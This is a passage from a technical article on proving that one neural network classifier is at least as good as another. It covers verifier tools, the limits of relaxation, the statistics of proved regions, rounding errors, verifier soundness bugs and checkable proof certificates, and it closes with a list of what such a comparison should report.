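By the estimates above, an ECG network has about 31,000 parameters and an EEG network about 81,000. The competition's CIFAR-100 networks have at least 30 times as many.

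But teams that attempt problems of these sizes can't always prove much about the networks. Tumlin and colleagues' tool NNV3 proved a small residual network for MNIST robust around all 25 test images, even with δ = 8/255 (about 0.031). On OVAL21, a convolutional benchmark from an earlier competition, it proved none of 30 claims, refuted ten, gave no answer on 14 and ran out of time on six, with a limit of 15 minutes per claim. Le and Cao's residual network for digits, described earlier, fell between these results, with about half of its regions proved at δ = 0.007.

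Robustness proofs for single residual networks exist at a δ about 30 times larger than the one used to compare convolutional image networks. Comparing two similar networks is harder, though. A robustness proof succeeds if the network's margin stays above zero, and a well-trained network often has a large margin at the sample. The relative margin of two similar networks starts close to zero, so a much smaller error in the bounds can make the proof fail.

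### A standard way to ask about two networks

The query format described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* lets a single query cover several networks and refer to their hidden layers. In principle, a user could ask whether two paired neurons stay within 0.1 of each other, and use the answer in a larger proof. Matthew Daggitt announced the format's release on the mailing list *vnn-list* on 14 December 2025.

The 2026 competition doesn't yet seem to include a pair of convolutional networks. Four of its benchmarks exist only in the new format. Two of these use a single network each, and the other two build on the fully connected collision-avoidance networks. One of the latter, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, has 50 networks and 50 queries, and its name suggests that it compares networks with the same layout.

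At least one competitor, PyRAT, could probably handle such a pair. This verifier from the French research institute CEA-List came third and supports convolutional networks. For 2026 its developers added queries about several networks, using zonotopes that track how the networks and their inputs are related. With a shared benchmark, we could measure how well this works on convolutional layers and compare it with α,β-CROWN on a merged pair.

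### What stops larger comparisons

Small convolutional networks can be compared by proof. The published comparisons described here cover networks with at most four convolutional layers and include no pair of residual networks. The local proofs cover only regions that are very small for images and EEGs. Memory, relaxation error and missing tool support could each explain these limits, but they matter at different points.

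Memory hasn't been the obstacle so far. With the layer sizes estimated above, the linear constraints of an EEG network contain about three million nonzero coefficients, three to four times as many as those of the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, which Baninajjar and colleagues compared on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. An ECG network has about 80,000, a tenth as many as the CIFAR-10 networks. The CIFAR-10 comparisons took about two seconds per linear program, so an ECG comparison with two classes, which needs two programs, should take a few seconds at most. The paper gives running times only for fully connected networks, but the researchers have published their code, so others could measure the times for convolutional ones.

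Memory would become a problem for differential zonotopes on larger networks. The earlier estimate for two layers of 32 filters on a 32×32 image was almost 10 gigabytes. This would fit on the 24-gigabyte graphics card that ten of the 13 competing tools ran on, but a residual network with many such layers probably wouldn't. Developers of single-network tools are working on the same problem, and this year the nnenum team reduced the memory its tool needs for convolutional layers.

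Relaxation error is the most likely limit on the size of the regions. The joint linear program relaxes each network's neurons separately. On the fully connected networks, its bounds for quantised copies widened about a hundredfold when δ grew tenfold, while those for distilled copies widened only about elevenfold. Convolution doesn't prevent this widening, and max-pooling adds to it. A faster computer wouldn't tighten the bounds, because the linear program already finds the best bound that its relaxation allows. Tighter bounds would require splitting neurons or tracking the differences between the two networks' neurons.

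VeryDiff and NeuroDiff have no published results on convolutional layers, and SABRE doesn't compare two networks. The rules for combining their methods are known, so building a tool that compares convolutional networks is mostly programming, which has become much faster. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built a new verifier, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition.

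Residual networks that classify digits would be a sensible next test. Tools that verify one network at a time can already prove many claims about them, and an 8-bit copy has the same layout as the original, so each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Setting δ to 1/255 would give the smallest region that contains a different 8-bit image.

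## From proofs on small regions to a verdict on two networks

A local proof covers the inputs near one sample, but an engineer has to accept or reject the candidate network as a whole. The engineer therefore has to combine the results from many regions and decide how far to trust the regions and the verifier.

### Four outcomes in each region

We can test directional implication both ways in every region. The verifier either finds a proof or doesn't in each direction, so each region has four possible outcomes. The table shows invented results for 100 regions.

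| Candidate right wherever the reference network is | Reference network right wherever the candidate is | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Proved | 35 |
| Proved | Not proved | 30 |
| Not proved | Proved | 20 |
| Not proved | Not proved | 15 |

The candidate has 30 one-way proofs and the reference network has 20, but this doesn't show that the candidate is better. The candidate may make new errors in the 20 regions where only the reference network has a proof, and good results in other regions don't cancel them. A more precise verifier might also turn some one-way results into two-way ones. Someone replacing the reference network needs only the first column, where the verifier found proofs for 65 regions and none for the other 35.

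With three networks, comparing each pair by which is better in a majority of regions can even produce a cycle. Here, one network is better than another in a region if it is right on every input where the other is right, and also on some inputs where the other is wrong. This relation is transitive within each region. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C in the first region, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. Then A is better than B in two of the three regions, B is better than C in two, and C is better than A in two.

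Ties are the regions in the first row, where both implications hold. In the 15 regions in the last row, neither implication was proved. One possible reason is that both are false. For example, if the reference network's margin is x + 0.5 and the candidate's is 0.5 − x, with x between −1 and 1, each network is wrong on inputs that the other gets right. But even two identical networks can end up in the last row if the relaxation is too loose. A report should therefore divide "not proved" into refuted and undecided.

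Whether two networks tie depends on the size of the region. The ordinary and robustly trained networks that Baninajjar and colleagues compared tie on every sample at δ = 0.001, but their certified accuracies differ widely at δ = 0.04.

### Sampling error

Suppose a verifier proves the implication in 42 of 100 regions around randomly drawn samples. The standard error of this share is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or about 0.049. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 32% to 52%.

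This interval estimates the share of regions that the verifier could prove within its time limit. The share in which the implication is true may be much higher. If the verifier refuted 10 of the other 58 regions and left 48 undecided, the true share in the sample is anywhere from 42% to 90%. With sampling error, the range for the population is roughly 32% to 96%. Settling some of the undecided regions would narrow this range more than drawing new samples.

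The 30 and 20 one-way results in the table are also too close to show a difference. If each of the 50 regions were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five.

Even if the verifier proves all 100 regions, up to about 3% of the population could still be unprovable, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require proving about 3,000 regions without a failure. Baninajjar and colleagues needed 43.9 seconds per region for the larger CIFAR-10 networks, and at that rate 3,000 regions would take about 37 hours.

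These calculations assume independent random samples, but researchers often use the first 100 test images instead, as Baninajjar and colleagues did. MNIST's creators describe its first 5,000 test images as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so the first 100 may give too favourable a result. Competition benchmarks can give too unfavourable a result. The CIFAR-100 benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* excludes easy images but includes some with known counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the total.

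Heartbeats from the same patient aren't independent either. Suppose we take 100 beats from each of 14 patients, and the results for two beats from the same patient have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,400 beats then give roughly as much information about patients in general as 67 independent beats would. Adding more beats from the same patients barely helps, so the sample needs more patients.

### Proved shares and accuracy

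A candidate that gets every sample right can have a low proved share because the relaxation is loose, so a proved share of 42% doesn't mean that the candidate is right 42% of the time. We can measure its accuracy on the samples by running it on them. The proofs add information only about nearby inputs.

The proved share can be high even when both networks are poor. If the reference network is wrong on 40% of all inputs and the candidate makes the same errors, the implication is true everywhere. A more accurate candidate can still fail the implication by making new errors, on inputs the reference gets right. A comparison should therefore report the proved share, both networks' accuracies, and the number of new errors on the samples.

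### Do the regions match real inputs?

Choosing a region is part of specifying what the candidate must do. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue that boxes around known samples are too small to specify correct behaviour on new ones. They measured the distance between every pair of MNIST images of the same digit, using the largest difference in any pixel. Even the closest pair for each digit was much further apart than 0.05, the largest δ in the 2021 verification competition. Boxes of that size around the training images would cover none of the test images.

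Part of the reason is how a box measures distance. Moving a handwritten 1 sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1, even though the image still shows the same digit. An ECG has the same problem when a beat arrives slightly late, because the values on its steep parts change a lot. Boxes suit small, independent errors in each input value better than shifts or changes of shape.

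This criticism applies to the proofs but not to the sampling estimate. A proof around a recorded heartbeat probably doesn't cover any future heartbeat. But if future heartbeats come from the same population as the recorded ones, the share of recorded heartbeats for which the proof succeeded estimates how often a proof around a future heartbeat would succeed.

Geng and colleagues propose regions based on activation patterns. A pattern lists some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive, and the region contains every input that meets these conditions. To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run the training images of 1s through the network and keep each neuron that is in the same state for at least a chosen share of those images. Lowering the share adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it.

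| Share required | Test images of 1s that match (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

With the 99% pattern, Marabou proved that the network classifies every matching input as a 1, and 84% of the test images of 1s match. The 100% pattern was too loose for such a proof. Even within 0.2 of a single image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible, since these cover larger regions.

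Patterns can also be combined with boxes. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLUs, Geng and colleagues tested seven images that had counterexamples at δ = 0.012. With a 90% pattern added, Marabou ruled out one chosen wrong class for three of the seven at δ = 0.12. The counterexamples still existed but didn't match the pattern, so the network itself was no more robust.

To compare two networks, we could use the reference network's pattern as the region. This would fix the state of many of its ReLUs and make the proof easier. But nobody has checked that every input matching the pattern shows a 1, so claims that need a correct label would be unsafe. Top-1 equivalence would be a better choice because it only requires the two networks to predict the same class.

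### Wide regions and calibration

Confidence-based equivalence, which requires agreement only where the reference network is confident enough, can cover a wide box without labels. It also lets us transfer measured accuracy from one network to the other. Suppose the reference network has at least 0.9 confidence on 80% of heartbeats and classifies 98% of those correctly. If we prove equivalence at that threshold over a box that contains all these beats, the candidate chooses the same class for each of them, so it is also right on 98% of them and on at least 78.4% of all beats. A clinical trial of the reference network would then provide some evidence for the candidate's accuracy.

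Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how well the reference network's confidence matches its accuracy. If the reference network is right on only 70% of the beats where its confidence is at least 0.9, the proof shows that the candidate repeats the errors on the other 30%. Before relying on a threshold, we should count how many fresh samples meet it and how many of those the reference network gets right. A new sensor or a different group of patients requires a new count, because calibration on one population may not hold on another.

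### Rounding errors

A verifier can wrongly report a proof because of rounding or a bug. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a result. In ordinary double precision, computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested reliably accounted for such differences between the network in exact arithmetic and the network as it runs on a device.

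Linear programming solvers also accept small violations of their constraints, commonly up to about one millionth. This matters when we compare similar networks, because their relative margins are close to zero. A computed minimum of 0.01 is probably safe, but 0.0000001 could be a rounding error. We can require the minimum to exceed a small positive number larger than the possible errors of the solver and the device.

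Counterexamples near a boundary are just as uncertain. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the claim only if we allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. When comparing two networks, we can run each counterexample through both on the actual device.

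### Bugs in verifiers

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on claims known to be false. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. This gave them 206 regions with a counterexample that strong attacks couldn't find, so any proof that one of these regions has no counterexample must be wrong.

α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, both produced false proofs for networks with average pooling. The two tools used the same library to compute bounds, and it wrongly assumed that pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou produced false proofs for a network with a different activation function and for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. None of the tools produced a false proof for the fully connected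 ReLU networks or for the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling.

Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code, so a second tool should compute its bounds independently. Anyone comparing two networks can also run a simple version of this test by collecting regions where an attack has found a counterexample, switching off the verifier's own attack, and checking that it doesn't mark any of those regions as proved.

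An error in a certification program can affect almost every result. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a program that certifies robustness using a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit-recognition network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The program then reported that the network was correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images. The researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it certified.

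Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about programs written in it, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. Proving a whole modern verifier correct would be much harder. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved correct the part of one verifier that divides up the input region, but not the interchangeable routines that check each piece.

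### Proofs that others can check

We can make the verifier produce a certificate that a much simpler program checks, instead of proving the verifier itself correct. For a linear program, the certificate is a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction. In the earlier example, the margins were M = 2x + 0.5 for the reference network and M′ = 2x + 1 for the candidate. Violating margin preservation would require M′ − M < 0, but multiplying the first equation by −1 and adding the second gives M′ − M = 0.5. The checker only has to multiply and add, however long the solver took to find the multipliers.

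When the verifier splits neurons, the certificate becomes a tree. The checker confirms that each split covers both signs of the neuron's input and that every leaf has a valid contradiction. The verifier also records facts it derives, such as that a neuron is always inactive, and each needs its own proof. Many of these facts are unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that traces which facts the final contradictions use and deletes the rest. The method also drops a fact if the contradiction still holds without it.

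On the collision-avoidance networks, this reduced the average certificate from about 302,000 proof steps to 53,000, and the average time to check it from 66 seconds to 8. Across six sets of problems, the paper's best method made certificates 37–82% smaller but added 7–20% to verification time. Smaller certificates also need less memory. Removing only the unused facts raised the number of proofs completed on the collision-avoidance networks from 82 to 107.

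The networks in these tests were small, with up to seven layers of 250 neurons, and none was convolutional. The certificates also assume that the network computes without rounding. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that tools that produce certificates don't support the simplifications other verifiers use to handle larger networks. They propose proving a simplified network correct and separately proving that the simplification is valid.

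The joint linear program should be relatively easy to check because it doesn't split neurons. The checker would need only one list of multipliers for each rival class, and it would also have to verify the neuron ranges behind the relaxation. Rounding errors in the solver wouldn't invalidate the proof, since a checker can compute a valid, slightly weaker bound from slightly inaccurate multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes such checks, which use exact fractions and don't require trusting the solver. Baninajjar and colleagues' paper doesn't report any for pairs of networks.

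### What "at least as good" means

In this work, a network is capable if, on stated input regions, it either classifies correctly or produces outputs close to those of another network. A proof that a pruned heartbeat classifier is at least as good as the original doesn't cover a new type of arrhythmia, or show that either network is good enough to use on patients.

Comparing the general abilities of large language models is a different problem. A request for a summary or a computer program has many acceptable answers, so no single correct class exists from which to compute a margin. The rewordings of a question also don't fit in any obvious box around it. And large language models, with billions of parameters, are far too large for current verifiers. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of two vision transformers that classify small photographs. They have two or three layers and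 about 70,000 parameters, and their designers kept them that small because transformers are hard to verify.

### What to report

A report comparing two networks by proof should include:

- the exact claim and its direction, with any tolerance or confidence threshold
- how the researchers drew the samples, which ones they excluded, and how many patients or other independent sources the samples came from
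- δ in the input's own units, and the real variation it is meant to represent
- the numbers of regions proved, refuted and undecided in each direction, with a 95% interval for the proved share
- both networks' accuracy on the same samples, and the number of new errors
- for a confidence threshold, how many samples exceed it and how often the reference network is right on them
- the verifier's version, time limit, hardware and numerical precision, and the attack used to look for counterexamples
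- whether a separate checker or an independent verifier confirmed the proofs, and whether the counterexamples also fail on the device
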